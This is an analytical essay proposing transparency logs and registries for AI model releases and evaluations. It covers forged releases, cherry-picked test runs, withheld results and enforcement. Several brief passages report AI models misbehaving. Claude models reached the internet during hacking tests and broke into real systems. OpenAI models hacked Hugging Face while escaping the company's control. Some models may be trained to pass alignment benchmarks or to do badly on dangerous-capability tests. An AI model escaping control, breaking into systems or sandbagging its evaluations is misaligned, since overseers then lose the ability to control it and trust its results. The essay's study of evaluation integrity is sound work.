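### Forgeries, replacements and false origins

A log should work best against releases forged in the name of a publisher that is still active. If an attacker takes over a laboratory's signing account and users accept only logged signatures, the attacker has to create a log entry to publish a model in the laboratory's name. The laboratory can recognize that entry as forged because it knows it released nothing that day. This is an inference from certificates and from the attack on TanStack's packages. Laboratories also publish models far less often than Mozilla's staff request certificates, so they should get fewer false alarms.

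An alert for an exact name would miss an imitation, as it would have with the fake Go modules. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* exposed a fake of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, published by an account called Open-OSS. Alerts for entries under OpenAI's own name would not have caught it. The fake copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and included a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows machines. It showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the researchers thought this number was almost certainly inflated.

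The second threat is a silently replaced file. Someone who controls a hub, or a publisher's account on it, could swap a model's weights and keep its name. If the old signature stays in place, anyone who checks the file with the signing tool will notice. If the attacker can sign the new file too, the swap is visible only in the log's history, which then holds two hashes for one version. Any reader can look for that, as Source Spotter does in Go's database. But Go gives every release a version number, whereas programs often request a model by name alone and get the newest release. Two hashes under a bare name may just mean that the developer has updated the model, so a registry would need to require version numbers for this check to work.

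False claims about origin are harder to detect. A developer might claim a copy of someone else's model as original work. If the files are identical, their hashes match, and a reader of the log can see which entry came first. But the copier can get a new hash by changing a single weight. A developer might also sign a false statement about the training data. Systems like Atlas and AIBoMGen make this more difficult, because the developer would then have to get the false statement past the hardware or the platform.

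### What a correct hash leaves out

A hash shows that a user has the file the publisher released. It doesn't show whether the model is accurate, or whether its maker trained it to misbehave when given a certain phrase. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The platform in AIBoMGen records even a poisoned dataset, because it checks the data's format but not how the data will affect the model. A log can also carry signed test results, but these raise other problems.

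Watching the log carefully therefore wouldn't expose a harmful model that its real publisher released on purpose. But it would establish exactly which file the publisher released, so if someone later found a backdoor in it, users could tell whether they had that file.

### Which weights answered?

Many people use a model by sending questions to a company's servers, so they have no file to hash. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out that these users can't verify which version they are getting. The company might be running a cheaper one than they paid for, and the difference in quality may be hard to see.

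If the weights are public, an outsider can test the service by comparing its answers with those of a genuine copy. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester has to compare the frequencies of many answers. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 50% of the time. By the usual statistical formula, a tester needs about 200 answers to catch the substitute nine times in ten while wrongly flagging the genuine model one time in 20. If the company uses the substitute for only a tenth of its requests, the overall frequency drops from 60% to 59%, and the tester needs about 20,000 answers. A well-chosen set of questions would require fewer. A company that recognised the tester could also answer with the genuine model. If the weights are secret, the tester can only compare the service's answers with its own earlier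 ones.

Balan and colleagues propose having the company prove which weights it used. First it publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that reveals nothing about them but that the company can't later match to different weights. With each answer it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the answer came from the committed weights and the user's question without revealing the weights. A release log would be a natural place for the commitment, because the company would then risk discovery if it showed different values to different customers. The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs take. Balan and colleagues knew of no system that had joined proofs for every stage, from the training data to the answer.

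Trusted hardware offers a cheaper route. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that a trusted computer can issue a certificate saying that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. (This has nothing to do with web certificates.) For a hosted model it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer logs the hash of the weights and of the program that runs them.
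2. The hosting company loads both into trusted hardware, which computes the same hashes itself.
3. The hardware signs a statement that ties those hashes to the user's question and the answer.
4. The user's software checks the signature and looks up the hashes in the log.

The weights stay secret because only their hash leaves the machine. Spoczynski and colleagues cite work by Chrapek and others in which a system for adapting models such as Llama 2 ran less than 10% slower on trusted hardware. But the arrangement protects users only if their software rejects answers that come without a statement.

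The weaknesses of trusted hardware also matter more when serving a model than when training it. Atlas does not cover physical attacks on the machines, or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. That may be reasonable when a developer worries about a dishonest employee at a data centre. But if a user suspects the hosting company of swapping the model, that company owns the machine and can take as long as it likes to tamper with it.

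## What a registry of AI evaluations could and could not show

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers use the results to argue that a model is good enough, or safe enough, to release. A release log could hold signed results next to the hashes of the weights, but evaluations are harder to watch than releases because the usual fault is a missing entry, and a monitor can't send an alert about an entry that nobody made. For example, a developer might run a test five times and report only the best run, or test one version of a model and release another.

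Nor does anyone find their own name misused. A bank can recognise a forged certificate because it carries the bank's name. A flattering test score carries the name of the developer who picked it, and only that developer knows the other scores. Even the omission attack on certificate logs leaves more to go on, because the victim's browser holds an SCT for the hidden certificate. An unreported test may leave nothing in anyone else's hands. (These comparisons are inferences from certificate logs. Nobody seems to have built a log of this kind for AI evaluations yet.)

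### Picking the best run

Suppose a developer will call a model safe if it solves fewer than 40 of 200 hacking tasks. The model really has a 23% chance of solving each task, so on average it solves 46 and should count as unsafe. But luck varies, and in about 14% of runs it solves fewer than 40. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance of getting at least one such run is about 52%. A reader who is shown only that run sees a genuine score from a genuine test. (The calculation treats every attempt at every task as independent. Scores would vary less if the model always solved the same tasks.)

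The same trick works on leaderboards, which are public rankings of models, if a developer can enter several versions and publish only one. If ten equally good versions each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and each gets 500 fresh questions, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average, with the extra three points due entirely to luck.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective publication among the threats to such research, for example when a team runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result. It also lists studies that nobody can repeat because they leave out the model's exact version or the instructions it received.

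### What published scores look like now

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and checked what information came with each. For 96.5% of the measures they examined, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers.

Of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party, and only 180 had scores from both the developer and an outsider. In those 180, the developers reported none of the basic settings, while the outsiders reported about 17% of them. A second score is the closest thing here to a check on the first. Where several organisations had published the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are probably due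 to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for variation between runs.

The study also shows how easily versions get mixed up. Different sources list one model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and the researchers had to build a program to match such names. A reader can't tell from the names alone whether they refer to the same version, but comparing hashes of the weights would show whether they do.

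The study covers only published results. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairings on agentic benchmarks, where models work through longer tasks with tools, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A developer who ran a safety test and kept the score private would not appear in either figure, so the 0.8% does not show that unreported safety tests are rare.

The platform has a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers file before they see any results. The field is empty throughout the collection. Reuel and colleagues chose to leave the recording of decisions made before a run to separate preregistration systems.

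### What an entry could record

A registry would need entries from both before and after a test to expose selective reporting. Before the test, the developer would log a commitment to the test plan and the hash of the model. Afterwards, it would log the result, a hash of the full transcripts and the names of those who ran the test.

One reporting standard already includes part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. At a minimum, a developer must state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it preregistered that interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. This is meant to stop developers from changing their criteria after seeing the scores.

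A registry entry that names only the evaluator can mislead. In September 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Listing METR as the evaluator would be accurate, but the entry would also need to say who produced each score and who could change the wording.

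### A commitment made before a test and opened afterwards

A developer may not want to publish its plan in advance, since the plan could reveal an unannounced model or let people prepare for the test. A hash commitment fixes the plan without revealing it. With the hacking test from above, it would work like this:

1. On Monday the developer writes the plan: the hash of the model, the hash of the file containing the 200 tasks, one run, and the rule that fewer than 40 solved tasks counts as safe.
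2. It adds a long random number to the plan, computes the hash of the two together and puts only that hash in the log. The log writes the date.
3. On Wednesday it runs the test, and the model solves 46 tasks.
4. On Friday it opens the commitment by publishing the plan, the random number and the score. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with Monday's entry.

The random number keeps a rival from guessing the plan behind a hash. A rival might know that the developer always uses one of five task sets, each with 200 tasks, and varies only the pass mark. That leaves about a thousand possible plans, and a laptop could hash them all almost instantly to find the match. If the hash also covers a random number, the rival has to guess that too.

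Suppose the developer doesn't like the 46 and wants to cheat.

| Cheat | Does the opened commitment expose it? |
|---|---|
| Raise the pass mark from 40 to 50 | Yes, because the changed plan gives a different hash |
| Replace some tasks with harder ones | Yes, once someone can hash the task file |
| Release a different model from the one tested | Yes, if outsiders can hash the released weights |
| Log five plans and open only the best | Only if someone notices the four unopened ones |
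| Try the test in private, then write a plan that fits | No |
| Report 36 solved tasks instead of 46 | No, unless someone else saw or can repeat the run |
| Train the model to do badly on these tasks | No |

A commitment also can't show how hard the tester tried. A model given poor instructions or no tools may solve fewer tasks than it could, and the plan might call for testing it that way.

Any system of signed records can contain false entries like the fake score in the sixth row. In *AIREP*, Abak (2026) proposes an experimental format for signed records of what AI systems decide and do, and warns that someone with a valid key can sign a false report or leave events out. Trusted hardware could reduce the problem by signing a statement that a particular program ran the logged tasks on the logged model, but it couldn't show whether the tasks measure anything dangerous. Allen and colleagues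 describe the same limit for oracles, which fetch outside data for a trusted computer. An oracle can prove that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is accurate.

### Dates and amendments

Much of the evidence here depends on the order of dates. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, preregistered its protocol in a public archive, and the archive's time stamp is earlier than the paper's first posting. This alone shows that the plan is older than the paper, but not that it is older than the results. To establish that, a reader also needs a date for the results. In the example above, the log provides dates for both the plan and the results, as long as the developer logs the transcripts as soon as the run ends.

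Honest researchers also change their plans. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes a workflow in which researchers register the rules for comparing models before they run anything. The project logged 147 amendments, each with a record of how the researchers had verified it, and the researchers stopped four faulty launches and restarted the work. A registry that refused amendments would penalize researchers for this kind of care, so it would be better to accept them and show readers which ones came after the results. But reviewing 147 amendments requires a reader who understands the project, and there may not be one.

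### Runs that nobody logged

Private trial runs are the hardest form of cheating to deal with. Readers of evaluations could ignore any score without an earlier commitment, much as browsers refuse certificates without SCTs. But a developer could still run the test privately and see the result before committing.

One way round this is to test something that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) deals with researchers who use a language model as a tool in their studies and can try one model or setting after another until the result looks good. The paper's own study shows the remedy:

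1. The researchers tried 14 existing models on two tasks, with 11 configurations each.
2. On March 25, 2026 they preregistered the final protocol, along with a rule for which future models would count. These had to be mid-tier conversational models from four named companies, released after that date.
3. They ran the protocol on the first model to qualify, Grok 4.20. That was the confirmatory test.
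4. They repeated it on five later releases to see whether the result held.

The researchers could not have tried Grok 4.20 beforehand if it wasn't available to them, so the timing itself is a safeguard. This works for outsiders but not for a developer, which has its own model months before the public does. This suggests that for a developer's own tests, somebody else would have to hold the tasks and hand them over only after the commitment is in the log. Readers would then have to trust whoever holds the tasks.

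Some runs go missing by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI-driven search to scan about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into real systems. It found three, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious.

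Anthropic missed some of its own tests when it tried to account for them, and it noticed because an outsider was about to look. If the testing software had written an entry to an index at the start of every run, Anthropic could have checked its search against that index. Abak's format would suit this purpose. Each record has a sequence number and the hash of the record before it, and an independent witness can sign the latest one. Removing a record from the middle would break the chain, but a run that the software never recorded would leave no gap.

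The number of entries wouldn't rule out an index with a line for every evaluation run. In 2020, the certificate logs on Apple's list took in 481 million records in about six weeks. But the index would be hard to interpret, because a line means little to anyone who doesn't know why the developer ran that evaluation.

### Counting overdue results

Drug companies faced the same temptation, since they could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. Trial registers were set up partly to deal with this. In the United States, sponsors of many drug and device trials must enter them in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and generally must post results within a year of completing them. Anyone can then list the trials whose results are overdue, and the law provides for fines. These rules alone don't show how many sponsors comply, or whether public counts of overdue trials or the threat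 of fines change the behaviour of the rest.

An evaluation log could borrow the due date. If every commitment had to state when the developer would open it, a simple program could list the four unopened plans in the table above as overdue, without needing to understand the tests. Judging by the certificate logs, this is the kind of check most likely to get done, because linters caught broken rules that people had overlooked at small CAs.

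AI evaluations differ from clinical trials in ways that would make them harder to register. A clinical trial involves patients, doctors and an ethics committee, who know about it even if it is never registered. A developer can run an evaluation overnight on its own machines without anyone outside the company knowing. It is also fairly clear what counts as one clinical trial, whereas developers test a model repeatedly during training, and someone would have to decide which of those runs the registry covers. A rule that covered only the "final" test would let the developer decide which test is final.

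Deadlines for reporting results in an evaluation registry would also have to be short, either a matter of weeks or before the model's release. A year's wait may be tolerable for a drug that will be on sale for decades. But the four companies covered by *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* released six qualifying models within a few months, so a result that took a year would often describe a model that newer ones had replaced.

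Registration also takes effort. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for making preregistration compulsory in AI research, cites findings that it can add stress and lengthen projects, although researchers still generally recommend it. AI research venues did not require preregistration when the paper appeared.

### When the public can't see the evidence

Even a complete registry would help only to the extent that readers could judge its contents, and METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 suggest that they may have limited ability to do so.

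In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with parts removed. In one section, Anthropic argues that there is little risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their makers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

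Somebody who read only the public report would have had a better opinion of the monitoring than somebody who had also read the internal one. The public report could create that impression without containing a false statement, and checking its hash would not have revealed the difference. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight, since they had only the internal report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing.

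METR had much more access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders trying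 to judge whether they had must rely largely on METR's word.

A log could make the withheld part harder to tamper with. The developer would split the full report into passages, hash each one with its own random number, and combine the hashes into a Merkle tree. It would log the root and publish the passages it was willing to share, each with an inclusion proof. METR could confirm that the root matches the version it read. If a court or regulator later demanded the rest, it could detect any passage the developer had since rewritten. The public still couldn't assess the withheld evidence. This scheme extends how certificate logs work, and none of these reviews proposes it.

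Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic doubt about verifying and auditing. She writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a capable model might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. If it has, a developer could log every plan on time, open every commitment and report every run truthfully, and readers of the registry would still get the wrong idea of the model.

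## Who would have reason to watch an AI registry, and who would pay

Reading a registry of AI releases and tests would take time and skill, and most of the benefit would go to people who did none of the reading. If someone finds and reports a forged release, everyone who would have downloaded it is safer. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, meaning people can enjoy it without paying for it and without leaving less for others.

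Suppose watching a registry properly costs $500,000 a year and would save 1,000 companies an average of $2,000 each in annual losses from forged or misdescribed models. Together they would save $2 million, four times the cost, but no single company would spend $500,000 to save $2,000, and each can hope that another will pay. That is roughly why rekor-monitor, the program that watches Sigstore's log, needed a grant.

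### Nine candidates

The table is an inference from how people use certificate and software logs.

| Candidate | False or missing entries it could recognise | What it gains by reporting | What might keep it quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a model | A release forged in its own name | Fewer victims who blame it | Embarrassment over a stolen key |
| Rival developer | A copy of its own model, implausible scores | Customers | Fear of the same scrutiny |
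| Company that deploys models | A hash that differs from the file it runs, a promised test with no result | A safer product | Dependence on the supplier |
| Model hub | An old name with a new owner, uploads with no entry | Users' trust | Loss of uploads, its own mistakes |
| Insurer | Entries that contradict a client's application | Fewer claims | The value of knowing what competitors don't |
| Evaluator | A result it didn't produce, a missing test that it took part in | A name for independence | Confidentiality terms, need for access |
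| Regulator | Overdue results, entries that contradict documents it can demand | Its legal duty done | Small staff, lobbying |
| Journalist | Contradictions, and gaps that a source points out | A story | Legal threats, lack of expertise |
| Volunteer | Broken rules, names that imitate others | Standing among peers | Lack of time and money |

The publisher is the best watcher for forged releases, but others need to watch for missing test results and false scores, because the publisher may be responsible for those.

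Volunteers have already done this kind of work with ordinary documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and forbids misleading statements about whether they follow it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, compared OpenAI's framework with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex and alleged a breach. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached the framework's "high risk" level for cybersecurity, but that OpenAI appeared not to have put the matching safeguards in place before deployment. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Anyone could make the comparison because the documents were public, but hashes and dates in a log would not have settled a dispute about what a sentence meant.

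A rival has more money and expertise than a volunteer, but its complaints are suspect because it profits from them. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to make the law stricter. An expert quoted in Fortune that month said this might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. A registry can avoid having to judge a rival's motives by asking for evidence that others can check, such as two different hashes for one version of a model.

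Companies that deploy models have a direct interest in reading the entries. A guide to SB 53 on the legal site Mondaq suggests that they review developers' reports and use contracts to require developers to supply them. However, a company that finds a problem can switch supplier and say nothing, which protects its own customers but leaves other companies' customers exposed. An insurer could also keep quiet, because if it learns that a developer hides bad results, it can charge that developer more, and it loses this advantage once other insurers know.

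Evaluators see more than any of these, but the developer sets the terms of their work. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, though it didn't.

A regulator can demand unpublished documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 while investigating incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office also monitors the wider industry's compliance with California law. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several EU countries still have to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

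Journalists, like most outsiders, can report that a test is missing from the registry only if somebody tells them. Their source is usually an employee rather than a reader of the registry, and may be the only person who knows the test took place and is willing to talk. SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, and the law firm Steptoe says that once the employee makes an initial showing, the burden of proof moves to the developer. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection.

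### How browser makers got people to watch

Certificate Transparency faced the same problem and partly solved it. Browser makers refuse certificates without proof of logging, so CAs log them whether or not they care who reads the logs. Root programs can withdraw trust from a CA, so a reader who finds a misissued certificate can report it to someone with power over the CA. SSLMate can sell an alert about a company's own name to that company alone, so the alert isn't a public good. In the discussion that Kimura started, Ayer wrote that SSLMate also charges for the dedicated index needed to search the very largest domains.

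Paid alerts are only a partial solution because domain owners who don't know they need them won't buy them. The best-known free certificate search, crt.sh, depends on the budget of one certificate authority.

Browser makers can also choose between mild and severe penalties, which makes it easier to impose one at all. Ayer describes several that fall far short of removal:

- In 2011 an attacker broke into a reseller of the CA Comodo and obtained certificates for google.com, mozilla.org and skype.com. Comodo contained the damage quickly and escaped sanctions, but it no longer lets resellers check who controls a domain.
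- In 2012 Trustwave admitted that it had sold a customer the means to intercept traffic. Mozilla thought it unfair to punish the first CA to confess, so it gave every CA two months to stop the practice.
- In 2013 the Turkish CA TURKTRUST turned out to have given two customers the power to sign certificates, by mistake as far as anyone could tell. Google stopped recognising its extended-validation certificates, the most expensive kind, and kept accepting the others.

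The Trustwave case matters most for AI. Most of what the public knows about AI companies' failed safeguards comes from the companies, and a registry that punished the first honest entry would get fewer of them. (That is an inference. Trustwave's amnesty may also have let off other CAs that had kept quiet.)

Large offenders are harder to deal with. In July 2024 an outsider told DigiCert that one of its checks of domain control might be faulty. One path through the company's software had left out an underscore that the rules require, Rowley reported in *DigiCert*, a ticket on Mozilla's tracker. Some services let anyone create an address under their domain but reserve addresses that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a stranger might have been able to pass DigiCert's check for such a service. The company's engineers had already fixed the fault during other work without noticing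 it.

The rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates, which it counted as 83,267 belonging to 6,807 customers. Some of these customers ran hospitals, telephone networks and other critical services, and said they couldn't replace their certificates in time. At least one obtained a court order blocking revocation. DigiCert then expected the work to take about 120 hours, five times the limit. A representative of Chrome's root program wrote that Chrome had no authority to grant exceptions to the rules, and that except in egregious cases it doesn't decide whether to trust a CA based on one incident.

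The public ticket still did some good. DigiCert had told the public that the risk was a chance match between random values, which is practically impossible. A commenter on the ticket explained what the underscore is really for and pointed out that DigiCert's explanation made a serious flaw look harmless.

### Who could play the browser's part for AI

Most people reach most websites through a browser, which automatically checks every connection. AI has no equivalent. Someone who downloads a model's weights uses a hub and a program that loads the files, while someone who uses a chatbot deals only with a company's servers. Five kinds of enforcer could each fill part of the browser's role, but none does yet, so the arguments about them are inferences.

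Model hubs are the closest match to browsers. A hub such as Hugging Face already handles the files and could refuse to list a model that has no log entry, and the loading program on the user's machine could repeat the check. Both checks would run automatically, as a browser's does. But hubs compete for uploads, and a publisher who dislikes the rule can put the weights on another site. The log should also expose what hubs do, so a hub that both signs models and decides which signatures count would be checking its own conduct.

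Many companies run AI on computers rented from cloud providers, so a rule in a few of those providers' catalogues and contracts would cover a large part of the market, including models whose weights are secret. Google already blocks orphaned models on its cloud service. But some cloud providers also develop models. Google, for example, would be enforcing a rule on competitors that its own Gemini must also satisfy. The rule also would not cover developers that run their models in their own data centres.

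Apple and Google already reject apps from their stores and apply CT rules to their devices. They could require every app to name the logged models it uses. But most AI apps send questions to a remote server, where the developer can change the model without changing the app, so the stores could not check the answer.

Large buyers, especially governments, can require logging in their contracts without waiting for a new law. Of the private routes, only this one could easily cover test results as well as files. However, it protects only what the buyer buys. An official who badly wants a certain model may also waive the rule, and small suppliers may find the paperwork harder than large ones do.

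A law can cover everyone in a country, including developers who would rather not deal with hubs or government buyers, and it can penalize those who leave out an entry. But it covers only what its drafters foresaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while escaping the company's control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 did not cover the incident and that OpenAI revealed it unprompted. In Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls the gap a mistake. The governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53.

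Hubs and loading programs therefore look most promising for releases, because software can refuse a file that lacks a valid registry entry. A model runs just as well without a test score, so somebody has to decide to reject it when its results are missing, and only buyers and governments seem likely to do that.

Some blockchain developers would prefer that a community of participants make such decisions, with no central enforcer. According to Allen and colleagues, this kind of governance has not yet seen real adoption in mainstream AI.

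### A rough estimate of detection

A forged model release has to pass through the same five steps as a misissued certificate before anyone acts on it. We can compare remedies by estimating the chance that each step works if the steps before it have worked.

| Step | Chance | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| The forged release is in the log | 0.95 | Assumed |
| A monitoring service returns it | 0.86 | Measured for crt.sh in 2018 |
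| The publisher has alerts switched on | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Someone recognises the release as forged | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Someone acts on the report | 0.9 | Assumed |

The chance that a forgery would be punished is 0.95 × 0.86 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.29. If the monitoring service returned every entry, the chance would rise to 0.34. If instead nine publishers in ten had alerts switched on, it would rise to 0.53. With both changes, it would be 0.62.

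Four of the five numbers are guesses, and the estimate depends heavily on the guess about alerts. If only one publisher in ten had alerts, the result would be 0.06. Even Mozilla and Cloudflare struggled to set up useful alerts, so a low figure is plausible for hobbyists who upload a model occasionally.

Even the measured number comes from certificate monitoring. It is crt.sh's result for the most popular websites in the 2018 study by Li and colleagues. Using crt.sh's result for small sites, which was over 99%, would put the estimate at about 0.34. Ayer disputes that study and also wrote in Kimura's discussion that some certificates counted as missing from SSLMate came from CAs that browsers don't trust. A log of AI models would also be far smaller than the certificate logs, so its monitors might do better.

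Adding an independent reader helps more than perfecting the monitoring service. Suppose a volunteer or a rival, working separately from the publisher, gets action on 20% of logged forgeries. The publisher's chain misses 69% of logged forgeries, and the second reader misses 80% of those. That leaves 55% undetected, and the overall figure rises from 29% to 43%.

None of this helps with an evaluation that a developer never logged.

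### What a watched registry would need

The first requirement is that the program that loads a model refuses it without proof that the log contains its entry. Hubs and the makers of loading programs would have to change their software, and older models would stop working unless someone logged them first. An entry needs only a name, a version and a hash, and the name is public by the day of release, but companies may still object that entries give away secrets, as some did about certificates for unannounced products. Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case, because even the name may be secret.

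Small publishers have better reason to complain. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials, and describe manual upkeep as a significant barrier. If a registry asked for much more than a hash, many hobbyists would give up or copy someone else's form. The hub could make the entry for them, as Kaggle does, but that would also let it make false ones.

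The second requirement is that publishers receive alerts about releases under their name unless they opt out. Sending the alerts costs almost nothing, and the main burden is on the attention of the people who receive them. A publisher could avoid alerts about its own releases by authorising them in advance, as with Ayer's tool for Go. The objection is that a name doesn't establish who controls an account. Somebody who takes over an abandoned account would receive its alerts, and releases under lookalike names would not trigger any.

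Third, somebody has to test the monitors by planting harmless releases in the log and checking which services return them. If a service misses a share *m* of all entries, the chance that it returns all *n* planted entries is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. So when Li and colleagues got back all 102 of their own certificates, they could be fairly confident that those services missed less than 3% of similar certificates. A tester needs about 300 planted entries to lower that limit to 1%. Some should be awkward, such as names in unusual alphabets, because those are the entries that parsing faults hide.

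A publisher could even let the tester forge a release in its name to see whether its staff notice. The test would be mostly automated, but the fake entries would pollute a public record and could trigger a real block. The tester can reduce that risk by logging a commitment to the list of fake entries before the test and revealing the list afterward.

The fourth requirement is a staffed address for reports, with deadlines. DigiCert said one root cause of its 2024 incident was that it hadn't taken outside reports seriously when they lacked serial numbers, and Cloudflare mishandled two reports about 1.1.1.1. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people. Deadlines can also do harm, as DigiCert's customers argued in court. A deadline for answering a report is easier to meet than one for withdrawing a model that a hospital depends on, so a registry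 could be strict about the first and set the second case by case. The EU's new rules are slower. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the EU's AI Office up to four months to say whether it will act when a national authority asks it to act against a system it supervises.

Fifth, some watchers need pay. The grant for rekor-monitor came to $300 an hour. At that rate, a full-time watcher working 1,800 hours a year would cost $540,000. That is about 0.1% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large, so a small levy on such companies would pay for a team. But this risks capture, because watchers who depend on developers' money may become reluctant to annoy them. CAs likewise choose and pay their own auditors. Putting the levy into a common fund and having someone other than the developers choose the watchers reduces this dependence. Rewards for each valid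 report reduce it further, though they also attract worthless reports that somebody has to sort.

The last requirement is a sanction. Browser makers made Symantec log all its certificates before they withdrew trust. A registry could likewise begin with a public notice, then demand outside checks on a developer's next releases, and refuse new entries only in the worst cases. Sanctions also harm users who rely on the model, and the harm grows with the size of the offender, as DigiCert's case shows. Smaller developers may reasonably fear that the rules will affect them most. Rivals might also file complaints to hurt each other, which is one more reason to accept only evidence that others can check.

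### What the law requires now

The database required by the EU's AI Act comes closest to a public AI registry. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, schools and policing, but not the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration* reproduces the rule that a provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 71* adds that the database must be public and machine-readable and that providers fill in their own entries.

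The EU's database of high-risk AI systems isn't a transparency log. The AI Act requires providers to keep their entries up to date, but Article 71 doesn't require the Commission to preserve older versions, so a reader may be unable to prove what an entry used to contain. The database also has large gaps by design. According to the Commission's questions and answers, private companies need not register the systems they use, and only national authorities can see entries in some security-relevant areas. Yet the front page of the prototype, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

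The 2026 amendment removed information that watchers could have used. A provider may decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission first proposed to drop registration for these systems, and the final text restored it with fewer details, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. The deleted fields include the provider's short summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the list of countries where it is on sale. The provider still has to write up its reasoning, but only the authorities can ask to see it. Outsiders can now find out that a company claimed the exemption but not its reasons, which are the part most likely to be wrong.

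Most duties for these high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, but the amendment didn't change the start date of the separate article on registration. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, notes that companies might therefore have had to register from August 2, 2026, although the Commission doesn't expect to open the register until the second half of 2027. Systems already on the market before the main duties begin are exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. Tech Policy Press quotes a member of the European Parliament who called this an incentive to launch the riskier systems early.

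In August 2026 the prototype listed 22 uses of AI by public bodies, which look like test data. A product called VisionAI 3000 accounts for six of the 15 rows visible on the European Commission's *Deployments* page. The Stockholm Border Control Agency appears to use it for education, and also appears to run an agriculture monitor. Anyone can see that these entries are odd, but only the agency could confirm an entry saying that it used a plausible border-control system. The register does collect the names and contact details of the people responsible for each entry, which an alert service would need.

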